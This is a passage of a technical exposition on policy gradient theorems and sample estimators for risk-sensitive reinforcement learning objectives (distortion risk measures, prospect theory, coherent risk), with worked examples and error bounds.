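$$\rho_g(\theta)=\int_0^{M} g\big(1-F(x)\big)\,dx-\int_{-M}^0\Big(1-g\big(1-F(x)\big)\Big)\,dx.$$

Fix a threshold $x$. The probability that the return is at most $x$ is the expectation of an indicator, a variable that equals 1 when $R\le x$ and 0 otherwise:

$$F(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{R\le x\}\big]=\sum_\tau \mathbf 1\{R(\tau)\le x\}\,p_\theta(\tau).$$

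The indicator does not contain $\theta$, because the parameters change how likely an episode is but not what it returns. Only $p_\theta$ needs differentiating, and $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$ gives

$$\nabla F(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{R\le x\}\,\psi\big].$$

This step moves a derivative inside a sum over episodes, which is always allowed when the number of possible episodes is finite. That number is finite if the sets of states and actions are finite and episode length is limited. Vijayan and Prashanth instead assume that every policy is "proper", meaning that from any state it has some chance of finishing within a fixed number of steps, and they infer a limit on episode length. This inference is wrong because an episode that ends with probability 1/2 at each step lasts two steps on average but has no maximum length. Adding a time limit repairs the argument. Lepel and Barakat assume a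 fixed length from the start, as do Pachal and colleagues.

The proof also assumes that the score of each action is bounded. Vijayan and Prashanth (2022), in *A policy gradient approach for optimization of smooth risk measures*, check this for softmax policies, which choose actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot f(s,a)}$, where $f(s,a)$ is a feature vector. The score is the chosen action's feature vector minus the policy's average feature vector, so its length is at most $2K$ if every feature vector has length at most $K$. If the number of steps is also limited, the score $\psi$ of a whole episode has length at most some constant $B$.

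If $g$ is differentiable, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla g\big(1-F(x)\big)=-g'\big(1-F(x)\big)\,\nabla F(x).$$

The remaining step moves the gradient inside the integrals over $x$. The dominated convergence theorem allows this if a single integrable function bounds the size of the integrand's gradient for all nearby $\theta$. Here a constant is enough. If the slope of $g$ never exceeds $G$, the gradient of the integrand is never longer than $GB$, and the range of integration has length $2M$. The constant 1 in the second integral disappears, the two integrals join up, and we get the DRM policy gradient theorem:

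$$\nabla\rho_g(\theta)=-\int_{-M}^{M} g'\big(1-F(x)\big)\,\nabla F(x)\,dx.$$

The minus sign appears because the objective rises when fewer episodes fall below a threshold. The slope of $g$ determines the weight of each threshold. For $g(s)=s^2$ the slope is $2(1-F(x))$, which is close to 2 at thresholds that almost every episode exceeds and close to 0 at thresholds that almost no episode exceeds. Thresholds below the worst possible return or above the best contribute nothing, since $F$ is fixed at 0 or 1 there.

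The derivation never uses the assumption that $g$ increases or that $g(1)=1$, so Pachal and colleagues state the same formula for distortion riskmetrics, with $h'$ in place of $g'$. They also assume bounded second and third derivatives of $h$ to analyze the objective's curvature, but the gradient formula involves only the first derivative.

### From thresholds to episodes

The theorem weights thresholds, whereas a policy gradient algorithm needs a weight for each episode. Substituting the expression for $\nabla F$ and swapping the order of integration and expectation gives

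$$\nabla\rho_g(\theta)=-\int_{-M}^{M} g'\big(1-F(x)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{R\le x\}\,\psi\big]\,dx=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\psi\int_{R}^{M} g'\big(1-F(x)\big)\,dx\right].$$

Fubini's theorem allows the swap because the integrand is bounded and the range is finite. The inner integral starts at $R$ because the indicator is 1 only from there upwards. It equals the integral from 0 to $M$ minus the integral from 0 to $R$. The integral from 0 to $M$ is the same for every episode, so it is a baseline and vanishes on average. What remains is the second form of the theorem:

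$$\nabla\rho_g(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(R)\,\psi\big],\qquad \varphi(v)=\int_0^v g'\big(1-F(x)\big)\,dx.$$

For negative $v$, the integral from 0 to $v$ is minus the integral from $v$ to 0. When $g(s)=s$, the slope of $g$ is 1 everywhere, so $\varphi(v)=v$ and we get the ordinary policy gradient. If we had kept the baseline, the weight would have been $R-M$ instead of $R$. Both weights give the same exact gradient, but their estimates from sample proportions have different noise.

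In their paper on smooth risk measures, Vijayan and Prashanth argue that likelihood ratios are not viable for some objectives, such as the mean combined with the variance, because the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[R^2]$ contains the gradient of the value function at every state. This is true if the gradient is broken down state by state. For whole episodes, however, the gradient is $\mathbb{E}[R^2\psi]$, and the two lines of algebra used earlier for the variance still work.

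### The gradient in the sure-2 example

Take again the choice between the sure 2 and the gamble on 5 or 0, and let the policy gamble with probability $p$. The return exceeds $x$ with probability $1-p/2$ when $x$ is between 0 and 2, and with probability $p/2$ when $x$ is between 2 and 5. Under $g(s)=s^2$ the objective is

$$\rho_g=2\left(1-\frac p2\right)^2+3\left(\frac p2\right)^2=2-2p+1.25p^2.$$

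The slope of $g$ is $2s$, so each unit of return between 0 and 2 adds $2-p$ to the weight $\varphi$, and each unit between 2 and 5 adds $p$. In the table, the score is the derivative of the action's log-probability with respect to $p$. The environment determines the outcome of the gamble, so the outcome does not affect the score.

| Return | Action | Probability | Score | $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ at $p=0.5$ |
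|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gamble | $p/2$ | $1/p$ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Sure 2 | $1-p$ | $-1/(1-p)$ | $4-2p$ | 3 |
| 5 | Gamble | $p/2$ | $1/p$ | $4+p$ | 4.5 |

For the threshold form, $F$ is $p/2$ on the first interval and $1-p/2$ on the second, so its derivatives are $1/2$ and $-1/2$:

$$-\Big(2\,(2-p)\cdot\tfrac12-3\,p\cdot\tfrac12\Big)=-2+2.5p.$$

For the episode form, multiplying probability, score and weight in each row and adding up gives

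$$\frac{0+(4+p)}2-(4-2p)=-2+2.5p.$$

Both match the result of differentiating the objective directly. At $p=0.5$ the derivative is $-0.75$, so the policy should gamble less. The scores in the table grow without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, which violates the bounded-score assumption. A softmax policy with $p=\sigma(\theta)$ avoids this because its scores are $1-p$ and $-p$. Its gradient is the derivative above multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is $-0.1875$ at $p=0.5$.

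### What the weight measures

The weight $\varphi(v)$ is the marginal value of an episode that returns $v$. Suppose we replace a small share $\delta$ of the policy's episodes, picked at random, with episodes that return exactly $v$. The DRM then changes by approximately

$$\delta\,\big(\varphi(v)-\mathbb{E}[\varphi(R)]\big).$$

In the example at $p=0.5$, the average weight is 2.625. Replacing 1% of episodes with ones that return 5 should therefore add about $0.01\times(4.5-2.625)=0.01875$ to the DRM, and the exact increase is 0.0189. The average weight differs from the DRM, which is 1.3125 here.

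Economists call such a function a local utility function, because the objective ranks small changes in the distribution as an expected-utility maximiser with utility $\varphi$ would. Outside reinforcement learning, *Flow Density Control* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning generative models, lists the same kind of derivative for several objectives under the name first-order variation. For conditional value at risk (CVaR), this derivative is proportional to the shortfall below the quantile and zero above it.

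The function $\varphi$ is local in the sense that it changes with the policy. At $p=0.5$ the gamble's average weight is 2.25 and the sure 2 has weight 3, so the gradient favours the sure 2. At $p=0.9$ the gamble's average weight is 2.45 and the sure 2 has weight 2.2, so the gradient favours the gamble, although neither option has changed. At each value of $p$, the difference between the two options' average weights is the derivative with respect to $p$. An implementation that computed $\varphi$ once and then trained on it as an ordinary reward would soon follow the wrong gradient.

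For a measure of spread, $\varphi$ need not increase with the return. The Gini deviation has $h(s)=s-s^2$ and slope $1-2s$, which is negative when more than half of episodes exceed the threshold. Its $\varphi$ therefore falls up to the median and rises after it. In the example at $p=0.5$, the weights for returns of 0, 2 and 5 are 0, $-1$ and 0.5, and the derivative is 1.25. The mean has derivative 0.5, so the mean minus the Gini deviation has derivative $-0.75$. This matches the earlier value because the difference is the DRM with $g(s)=s^2$.

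It also matters that $\theta$ changes the probabilities of returns, not the returns themselves. Under $s^2$, two equally likely returns $a$ and $b$ are worth three quarters of the smaller plus one quarter of the larger, an expression with a kink at $a=b$. *Payoff Kinks in Preferences over Lotteries* shows that rank-dependent preferences, the family to which DRMs belong, necessarily have such kinks. These kinks do not affect the policy gradient as long as each episode's return stays fixed while its probability changes. If the reward includes a penalty on the policy's action probabilities, the returns change with $\theta$, the gradient gains an extra term, and the kinks can affect it.

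### The gradient for cumulative prospect theory

Lepel and Barakat extend the episode form to the cumulative prospect theory (CPT) value. With gain and loss utilities $u^+$ and $u^-$ and probability weights $w_+$ and $w_-$, their theorem is

$$\nabla C(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(R)\,\psi\big],$$

$$\varphi(v)=\int_0^{u^+(v)}w_+'\big(P(u^+(R)>z)\big)\,dz-\int_0^{u^-(v)}w_-'\big(P(u^-(R)>z)\big)\,dz.$$

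The derivation requires continuous utilities, differentiable weights, and a differentiable policy that gives every action a positive probability. The policy may depend on the whole history of the episode.

Their proof avoids the theorems about exchanging limits. In a finite problem the gain utility can only take finitely many values, $0=y_0<y_1<\dots<y_K$, so the gain part of the objective is a finite sum:

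$$\sum_{k=1}^K (y_k-y_{k-1})\,w_+\big(P(u^+(R)\ge y_k)\big).$$

The expression $2g(1-p/2)+3g(p/2)$ in the gambling example is a sum of this kind. The derivative of each term contains the slope of $w_+$ and the gradient of a probability, which is again the expectation of an indicator times the score. An episode whose gain utility is $y_i$ appears in the first $i$ terms. Collecting those terms gives the first integral in $\varphi$, and the loss part works the same way. Lepel and Barakat conjecture that a similar theorem holds for discounted episodes of infinite length. They expect the long-run average reward to be harder, since the CPT value is nonlinear and may not behave well in the limit.

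The simpler cases follow by substitution:

- With undistorted probabilities, both slopes are 1 and $\varphi(v)=u^+(v)-u^-(v)$, so the method maximises expected utility. For example, doubling the utility cost of every loss just doubles the weight of episodes with a loss.
- If the reference point is also 0 and the utilities are $u^+(v)=\max\{v,0\}$ and $u^-(v)=\max\{-v,0\}$, then $\varphi(v)=v$, the risk-neutral case.
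- Keeping those utilities and setting $w_+(t)=g(t)$ and $w_-(t)=1-g(1-t)$ gives the DRM.

To check the DRM case for a negative $v$, note that the slope of $w_-$ at $t$ is $g'(1-t)$, so

$$\varphi(v)=-\int_0^{-v} g'\big(1-P(-R>z)\big)\,dz=-\int_v^0 g'\big(P(R\ge x)\big)\,dx,$$

where the second step substitutes $x=-z$. The probabilities of $R\ge x$ and $R>x$ differ only at isolated values of $x$, so this equals $\int_0^v g'(1-F(x))\,dx$. In the comments on their theorem, Lepel and Barakat apply $g$ to losses instead, which swaps the formulas for the two weights and so reverses the attitude to risk that a given $g$ expresses.

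### The dual route for coherent risk measures

Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, had already derived a gradient for a different class of objectives. They minimise the risk of a cost $Z$, which corresponds to $-R$. A coherent risk measure is convex, never falls when every cost rises, moves one for one with a constant added to the cost, and scales with the cost. Any such measure can be written as a worst case:

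$$\rho(Z)=\max_{\xi\in\mathcal U}\,\mathbb{E}[\xi Z].$$

An imagined adversary maximizes the expected cost by multiplying the probability of each episode by a weight $\xi\ge0$. The weights must average 1 and lie in a permitted set $\mathcal U$, called the risk envelope. For CVaR, the only other constraint is that no weight exceeds $1/\alpha$, so the adversary puts the maximum weight on the fraction $\alpha$ of episodes with the highest cost and zero weight on the rest.

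To differentiate this maximum, Tamar and colleagues use the envelope theorem. If $\theta$ changes slightly, the adversary's best weights change too, but adjusting them has no first-order effect because they were already optimal. We can therefore hold them fixed and differentiate only where $\theta$ appears explicitly. The constraints enter through Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much the maximum would change if a constraint were relaxed slightly. The result is

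$$\nabla\rho(Z)=\mathbb{E}\big[\xi^*\,\psi\,(Z-\lambda^*)\big]-\sum_i\lambda_i^*\,\nabla f_i(\xi^*;p_\theta),$$

where $\lambda^*$ is the multiplier for the condition that the weights average 1, and the $f_i$ are the other constraints that define $\mathcal U$. The proof assumes finitely many outcomes, bounded scores, and an explicit list of constraints that are convex in $\xi$ and smooth in the probabilities. Some choice of weights must also satisfy all the inequalities strictly.

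The correction terms vanish for CVaR, because the limit $1/\alpha$ does not depend on the policy, but they do not vanish in general. In the gambling example with $g(s)=s^2$, the adversary wants to make the expected return as low as possible, but must leave every event with at least the square of its original probability. At $p=0.5$ the best weights are 1.75, 1 and 0.25 on returns of 0, 2 and 5. They give the right objective value, 1.3125. But with the weights held fixed, the expected reweighted return has derivative

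$$2\cdot1\cdot(-1)+5\cdot0.25\cdot0.5=-1.375,$$

almost twice the true gradient. The limits on the adversary also shift with $p$. The binding constraints concern the events "return at least 2" and "return 5". Their multipliers are 2 and 3, the gaps between successive returns, and their corrections are $+0.25$ and $+0.375$, which bring the total to $-0.75$.

When the solution $\xi^*$ has no known formula, Tamar and colleagues estimate it by solving a convex optimisation problem over the sampled episodes at each policy update. This step is unnecessary for a DRM because the direct theorem only requires sorting the returns, an advantage that Vijayan and Prashanth stress. The direct theorem also covers distortions that are not cautious, which have no worst-case representation. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) nevertheless uses the dual approach,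 and its gradient formula also requires the solution to the inner problem.

The dual route is still useful for coherent measures that are not DRMs. One such measure combines the mean with the semideviation, which for returns is the root-mean-square shortfall below the mean, counting returns above the mean as zero shortfall. Tamar and colleagues derived an explicit gradient for it and tested it on a choice between three assets, using 10,000 samples for each gradient estimate. The first asset had a normal return with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the second had a normal return with mean 4 and standard deviation 6, and the third had a heavy-tailed return that was always above 1, with mean 3 and infinite variance.

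Maximising the mean minus the semideviation led to the third asset, which was the correct choice because the three assets score about 0.29, $-0.24$ and 1.64 on that objective. Maximising the mean minus the standard deviation led to the first asset, even though the third is more likely to exceed any given return. The standard deviation penalises large gains as well as losses, and the third asset's was infinite because of its gains alone.

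Tamar and colleagues also prove a gradient theorem for risk applied at every step. The gradient is an expectation over episodes in which the adversary has reweighted each transition, and it depends on a risk-adjusted value for every state. An algorithm based on the theorem therefore has to simulate the reweighted transitions and learn these values alongside the policy.

### Jumps, kinks and infinite slopes

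The derivation fails for value at risk (VaR), whose $g$ jumps. In the gambling example, the 0.25-quantile of the return is 2 when $p<0.5$ and 0 when $p\ge0.5$. The quantile's derivative is zero on both sides of the jump, so the gradient does not show that gambling less would help.

If the return has a smooth distribution with a positive density $f$, the quantile does have a useful gradient. *Quantile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning using Two-Timescale Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) differentiates both sides of $F(q)=\alpha$, where the quantile $q$ also depends on $\theta$. This gives $f(q)\,\nabla q+\nabla F(q)=0$, and so

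$$\nabla q=-\frac{\nabla F(q)}{f(q)}.$$

Both the quantile and the density are unknown. *Quantile-Based Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) drops the density, since dividing by a positive number changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. This is fine when the quantile is the whole objective, but if the objective also includes the mean, dropping the density changes the weight of the quantile relative to the mean.

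A kink in $g$ causes less trouble. CVaR's $g$ has one at $s=1-\alpha$, which affects the integral only if the survival function is flat at exactly that height. If the return has a positive density, the survival function is not flat there, and the formula holds with any value for the slope at the kink. If there are finitely many possible returns, it can be flat there. In the gambling example, CVaR of the worst quarter is $2-4p$ up to $p=0.5$ and zero afterwards, so its slope at $p=0.5$ is $-4$ on the left and 0 on the right. *Estimation, Sensitivity Analysis, and Optimization of Distortion Risk Measures via Simulation* (2026) treats piecewise-polynomial distortions, which include CVaR's, separately from other distortions.

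The common prospect-theory weights have infinite slope at 0 and 1, so no finite $G$ bounds the integrand and the proof as written fails. The exact gradient can still be finite. Since no episode's score is longer than $B$, the gradient of a survival probability $s$ is at most $Bs$ in length. It is also at most $B(1-s)$, because the scores average zero. The integrand is therefore at most

$$B\,g'(s)\,\min\{s,\,1-s\},$$

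which stays bounded for both the Tversky–Kahneman and the Prelec weights, because the slope grows more slowly than the probability shrinks. With finitely many episodes and every action possible, each survival probability is either constant in $\theta$ or strictly between 0 and 1, so the formula never needs the slope at an endpoint.

The main difficulty is estimating the gradient. Suppose a softmax policy takes a particular action in one of every 10,000 episodes on average, that action returns 1, everything else returns 0, and $g(s)=\sqrt s$. The exact gradient is about 0.005, but the slope of $g$ gives the rare episode a weight of 50. A batch of 1,000 episodes misses the action about nine times in ten. If the batch contains one such episode, the sample frequency is ten times too high and the estimated slope is about 16 instead of 50. Lepel and Barakat trim the ends of the weight function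 before estimating the gradient, and leave untrimmed weights to future work.

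## Estimating the gradient from sorted returns

The gradient formulas contain the distribution function $F$ of the return under the current policy, but $F$ is unknown during training. Two published algorithms replace it with sample proportions. Both sort a batch of returns and multiply each episode's score by a number computed from the gaps between neighbouring returns. There is also a third, shorter formula, but it estimates a different quantity.

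### The plug-in formula

Vijayan and Prashanth start from the threshold form of the gradient, $-\int g'(1-F(x))\,\nabla F(x)\,dx$, and put sample averages in both places where $F$ occurs. The estimate of $F(x)$ is the share of returns that are at most $x$. The estimate of $\nabla F(x)$ is the sum of the scores of those same episodes, divided by the batch size $m$. Both estimates change only at a sampled return, so the integral becomes a finite sum. One update has five steps:

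1. Run $m$ episodes with the current policy and record each return and score.
2. Sort the returns and keep each score with its return, so that $\psi_{(i)}$ belongs to $R_{(i)}$.
3. Compute the running totals $\Psi_i=\psi_{(1)}+\dots+\psi_{(i)}$.
4. Compute the gradient estimate
$$-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\big(R_{(i+1)}-R_{(i)}\big)\,g'\!\Big(1-\frac im\Big)\Psi_i\;-\;\frac1m\big(M-R_{(m)}\big)\,g'(0)\,\Psi_m.$$
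5. Add the estimate, times a step size, to the parameters.

The last term in step 4 covers the thresholds between the largest sampled return and $M$, the upper bound on the return. With $g(s)=s$, the whole sum equals the average of $(R_i-M)\psi_i$, so $M$ acts as a baseline. Vijayan and Prashanth set $M$ to the largest reward divided by $1-\gamma$, or to any tighter bound the problem allows.

A loose bound $M$ can add noise to the gradient estimate. Under $g(s)=1-(1-s)^2$, whose slope at zero is 2, raising $M$ from 5 to 100 shifts the estimate by $-190$ times the batch's mean score. The mean score averages zero over many batches but is not zero in any one batch. Under $g(s)=s^2$, the slope at zero is 0, so $M$ has no effect. Pachal and colleagues set $M$ to the largest return in the batch, which removes the term that depends on $M$. They also regroup the sum so that each score appears once,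 multiplied by a single number, which avoids repeated gradient computations.

### Estimating the weight first

Lepel and Barakat start from the episode form, $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(R)\,\psi]$, and estimate the function $\varphi$ separately. Their algorithm handles the full cumulative prospect theory (CPT) value:

1. Run $m$ episodes and record their returns and scores.
2. Run $n$ further, independent episodes with the same policy. Convert each return into a gain $u^+(R)$ and a loss $u^-(R)$, and sort the $n$ gains and the $n$ losses.
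3. For each of the first $m$ episodes, estimate $\varphi$ from the sorted lists.
4. Average the products of estimated weight and score over the $m$ episodes.
5. Add the result, times a step size, to the parameters.

For step 3, let the sorted gains be $Y_{(1)}\le\dots\le Y_{(n)}$, with $Y_{(0)}=0$, and let $k$ of them be at most $v$. An episode with gain $v$ then has the estimated gain weight

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}w_+'\Big(\frac{n-j}{n}\Big)\big(Y_{(j+1)}-Y_{(j)}\big)+w_+'\Big(\frac{n-k}{n}\Big)\big(v-Y_{(k)}\big).$$

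The loss weight has the same form and is subtracted. Take the earlier returns −8, 3, 4, 5 and 6 as the sorting batch, with a reference point of 0 and the sizes of gains and losses undistorted. Four of the five returns exceed any level between 0 and 3, and three exceed any level between 3 and 4, so an episode that returns 4 gets the weight $3w_+'(0.8)+w_+'(0.6)$. An episode that returns −8 gets $-8w_-'(0.2)$, because one of the five returns is a loss larger than any level between 0 and 8.

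Sorting takes on the order of $n\log n$ operations, which usually take little time compared with running the episodes. When probabilities and utilities are undistorted, the estimated weight is the return itself and the method is REINFORCE.

### Two batches of four episodes

The choice between a sure return of 2 and a gamble on 5 or 0 is simple enough to work through both formulas by hand. Suppose the policy gambles with probability $p=0.5$ and $g(s)=s^2$. The scores with respect to $p$ are $+2$ for the gamble and $-2$ for the sure option, and the true derivative is $-0.75$. To save episodes, the second method uses one batch for both purposes here.

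Suppose the batch returns 0, 2, 2 and 5, which are exactly the expected proportions. Three quarters of the returns exceed thresholds between 0 and 2, where the slope of $g$ is 1.5, and one quarter exceed thresholds between 2 and 5, where it is 0.5. The weights are therefore 0, 3, 3 and 4.5, and

$$\frac{2(0)-2(3)-2(3)+2(4.5)}4=-0.75.$$

For the plug-in formula with $M=5$, the running totals of the scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0. The two returns of 2 have no gap between them, so only two terms remain:

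$$-\frac{2(1.5)(2)+3(0.5)(-2)}4=-0.75.$$

Now suppose luck gives 0, 0, 2 and 5. Half the returns exceed thresholds between 0 and 2, so the slope there falls to 1. The weights are 0, 0, 2 and 3.5, and the episode form gives $(-4+7)/4=+0.75$. The running totals are 2, 4, 2 and 4, and the plug-in formula gives

$$-\frac{2(1)(4)+3(0.5)(2)}4=-2.75.$$

The two formulas give estimates with opposite signs, 3.5 apart, on the second batch. The episode form integrates the estimated slope from 0 up to the return, while the plug-in formula integrates it from the return up to $M$ and negates the result. The weights they put on an episode's score therefore differ by the integral over the whole range, which is $2(1)+3(0.5)=3.5$ for every episode. The estimates differ by 3.5 times the mean score, and they agree on the first batch because its mean score is 0 rather than 1.

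Lepel and Barakat stress that their estimator is not a plug-in estimator of the earlier kind, which is true when it uses separate batches. For a distortion risk measure (DRM) computed from a single batch, however, the two estimators differ only in their baselines, and neither baseline is especially good. Subtracting the batch's average weight is a natural third option.

### Bias and noise in the example

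Putting sample proportions into a nonlinear slope $g'$ causes the bias described earlier. Using the same batch to estimate the proportions and the gradient adds more bias, because each episode's own return affects the proportions that determine its weight. With $g(s)=s^2$, the slope is linear, so the first source of bias is absent and using two separate batches gives an unbiased estimate.

In a single batch of $m$ episodes, the episode form averages

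$$\frac{m-1}{m}(-0.75)+\frac2m(0.5),$$

where 0.5 is the derivative of the mean return. With $m=2$ this is $+0.125$, so the policy would on average learn to gamble more when it should gamble less. The plug-in formula averages $\frac{m-1}{m}(-0.75)$. It looks only at thresholds at or above each return, which that return never exceeds, so the episode's own return adds nothing to its weight. The bias is then a pure change of scale, which a larger step size offsets.

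The table gives the average estimate for two episode budgets and the standard deviation for the larger one. The two-batch estimator splits each budget equally between its batches.

| Estimator | Average, 4 episodes | Average, 100 episodes | Standard deviation, 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two batches, episode form | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0.89 |
| One batch, episode form | −0.31 | −0.73 | 0.75 |
| One batch, plug-in with $M=5$ | −0.56 | −0.74 | 0.43 |
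| One batch, average weight subtracted | −0.09 | −0.72 | 0.37 |

With 100 episodes, the bias is negligible compared with the noise, and the baseline matters more than the choice between the two algorithms. With four episodes, the ranking changes, and subtracting the average weight removes nearly all of the signal. Small groups need estimators designed to be unbiased at a fixed group size.

Using separate batches also wastes episodes here. The variance of the two-batch estimate is about $37.7/m+1.7/n$, so nearly all the noise comes from averaging the scores, and the sorting batch could be much smaller than the other. These figures come from one easy problem, however. A distortion with a steep slope for rare returns needs more sorted episodes because its weights depend on proportions that are hard to estimate.

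### Error bounds

Vijayan and Prashanth prove that the mean squared error of the plug-in estimate is at most a constant divided by $m$. If no episode's score is longer than $B$, the slope of $g$ never exceeds $G$ and its curvature never exceeds $K$, the bound is

$$\frac{32\,M^2B^2\,(e^2G^2+K^2)}{m},\qquad e\approx2.718.$$

The proof splits the error at each threshold into two parts, one from estimating $\nabla F$ with the slope kept exact, and one from the error in the slope caused by estimating $F$. The sample proportion is an average of bounded independent terms, so by the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality the chance of an error above $t$ is at most $2e^{-mt^2/2}$. Integrating this gives a mean squared error of at most $4/m$. A version of the inequality for vectors gives at most $4e^2B^2/m$ for the estimate of $\nabla F$, which is where the factor $e^2$ comes from. Multiplying the error in $F$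 by $K$ and $B$ and the error in $\nabla F$ by $G$, and then integrating over thresholds, gives the result.

The bound's $1/m$ rate is informative, but its constant is very loose. In the sure-2 example, with $M=5$ and $B=G=K=2$, the bound is about $107{,}000/m$, while the actual mean squared error is about $19/m$. Choosing a batch size by setting the bound equal to a tolerance would make the batch about 5,600 times larger than necessary in this example.

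Lepel and Barakat instead bound the error with high probability. Let $U$ be a bound on the utilities, $d$ the number of parameters and $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure, and let $G$ and $K$ now bound the slopes and curvatures of the two weight functions. The error is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if, up to numerical constants,

$$m\ge\frac{(BUG)^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac d\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad n\ge\frac{(BUK)^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac m\delta.$$

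The main tool for choosing the number of episodes, $n$, is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error of the sample distribution function at all thresholds at once. The chance that the largest error exceeds $t$ is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$, so 738 episodes are enough to estimate the whole function to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If the slope of a weight function changes by at most $K$ times the change in probability, every estimated gain or loss weight is then within $0.05\,KU$ of its true value. A Hoeffding inequality for vectors bounds the error from the remaining step, averaging weight times score. Because the first inequality covers every threshold simultaneously, the same argument works when one batch is used both to estimate the weights and to compute the average.

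The required $m$ depends explicitly on the number of parameters $d$ only through $\log d$. With $\delta=0.05$, going from a thousand parameters to a billion roughly doubles $m$. Estimators that perturb the parameters and compare objective values do not have this logarithmic dependence. The number of parameters can also affect $m$ indirectly, because $B$ bounds the length of the whole score vector and may grow with the network. Vijayan and Prashanth's mean squared error bound does not depend explicitly on $d$, but if we use Markov's inequality to turn it into a guarantee with failure probability $\delta$, $m$ must grow as $1/\delta$ instead of $\log(1/\delta)$.

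All these counts concern one gradient estimate. A training run needs one for every update.

### Steep and uneven weight functions

Both bounds require the slope of the weight function to change at a bounded rate. Lepel and Barakat also cover slopes that are only Hölder continuous, meaning that changing the probability by $t$ changes the slope by at most a constant times $t^\beta$, for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1. To reduce the slope error to $\varepsilon$, the probability error must fall to about $\varepsilon^{1/\beta}$, and the number of episodes grows as $\varepsilon^{-2/\beta}$. For $\beta=1/2$ this is $\varepsilon^{-4}$.

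The cautious distortion $g(s)=s^{3/2}$ has slope $1.5\sqrt s$, so it is an example with $\beta=1/2$. Its actual rate is better than the general bound because the slope changes fastest near $s=0$, where the sample proportion $\hat s$ is most accurate, with variance $s(1-s)/m$. Since $|\sqrt{\hat s}-\sqrt s|\le|\hat s-s|/\sqrt s$, the mean squared error of the estimated slope is at most $2.25/m$, and the usual $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rate still holds. The slower rate matters more for functions whose slope changes abruptly in the middle of the range.

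Common CPT weights have infinite slopes at the ends, so even the Hölder case does not cover them. They need the trimming described earlier, which cuts a piece of length $\nu$ off each end. Lepel and Barakat note that trimming also works for the Goldstein–Einhorn family, $w(p)=ap^b/(ap^b+(1-p)^b)$. The identity, quadratic weights of the form $p+\lambda p(1-p)$ with $\lambda$ between −1 and 1, and other smooth polynomials need no trimming.

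In the earlier example with $g(s)=\sqrt s$, trimming makes the estimated weight more accurate but changes the objective. Without trimming, a batch of 1,000 that happened to contain the one-in-10,000 action gave it a weight of about 16 instead of 50. With $\nu=0.01$, the same batch gives an estimate of 5.2, close to the correct weight of 5.4 under the trimmed function. However, the trimmed objective gives the rare action only about a ninth of its intended influence, and it gives an outcome with probability 1% a decision weight of 4.5% instead of 10%.

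For the square root, the maximum curvature grows roughly as $\nu^{-3/2}$ as $\nu$ shrinks, and the bound on $n$ contains the square of this curvature. Reducing $\nu$ from $0.01$ to $0.001$ therefore multiplies the bound by about 900. A sensible way to choose $\nu$ is to start from the rarest event whose weight should stay roughly unchanged, then check whether the batch contains enough such events to estimate its slope.

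### Episodes from another policy

Sometimes the episodes come from a different policy $b$, perhaps an older version or a safer one that already runs on the real system. Vijayan and Prashanth correct for this with the importance ratio

$$\omega=\prod_t\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

which states how much more likely the episode is under the policy being trained than under $b$. The transition probabilities cancel, so the ratio requires no model of the environment. It does require $b$ to give positive probability to every action that $\pi_\theta$ might take.

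Each episode now counts as $\omega$ episodes. The estimate of $F(x)$ is the sum of the ratios of all episodes with return at most $x$, divided by $m$, and the running totals in the plug-in formula add up $\omega_{(j)}\psi_{(j)}$ instead of $\psi_{(j)}$. Suppose the policy being trained gambles with probability 0.25 while $b$ gambles with probability 0.5. A gamble has ratio 0.5 and a sure 2 has ratio 1.5. If the batch is 0, 2, 2 and 5, the estimated $F$ is 0.125 between 0 and 2 and 0.875 between 2 and 5, both correct for $p=0.25$. The scores are now 4 and $-4/3$, so the weighted scores are again $+2$ and $-2$, and the formula gives

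$$-\frac{2(1.75)(2)+3(0.25)(-2)}4=-1.375,$$

which is the true derivative, $-2+2.5p$, at $p=0.25$.

The estimated proportions can exceed 1. With returns of 0, 2, 2 and 2, the ratios add up to 5, so the estimate of $F(2)$ is 1.25. Vijayan and Prashanth cap the estimate at 1, which can only bring it closer to the true value. Dividing by the sum of the ratios instead of by $m$ would also keep it from exceeding 1, but their theorem does not cover that variant.

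The error still falls as $1/m$, but the constant grows quickly. If no ratio exceeds $W$, the bound becomes

$$\frac{32\,M^2B^2W^2\,(e^2G^2+K^2W^2)}{m}.$$

If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 50 steps, the product $W$ is 117, and the $W^4$ in the curvature term is about 190 million. Reweighting is practical for short episodes or for two policies that are very close.

### A shortcut that estimates something else

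Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, proposed a simpler formula. It multiplies each return by the slope at its own rank, without adding up gaps. Pachal and colleagues adopted a version of it for distortion riskmetrics:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m R_{(i)}\,h'\!\Big(1-\frac im\Big)\psi_{(i)}.$$

The original version adds the slopes at two neighbouring ranks and normalises the weights over the batch. These steps make no difference in the limit of large batches.

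Both derivations expand a valid sorted estimate into products of one episode's return and the score of the same or another episode, then drop every product that involves two different episodes. The stated reason is that these products have mean zero. Given episode $i$, the score of an independent episode $j$ averages zero, so multiplying it by the return of episode $i$ adds only noise. Markowitz and colleagues add that the dropped terms are uncorrelated with the rest, so removing them must lower the variance.

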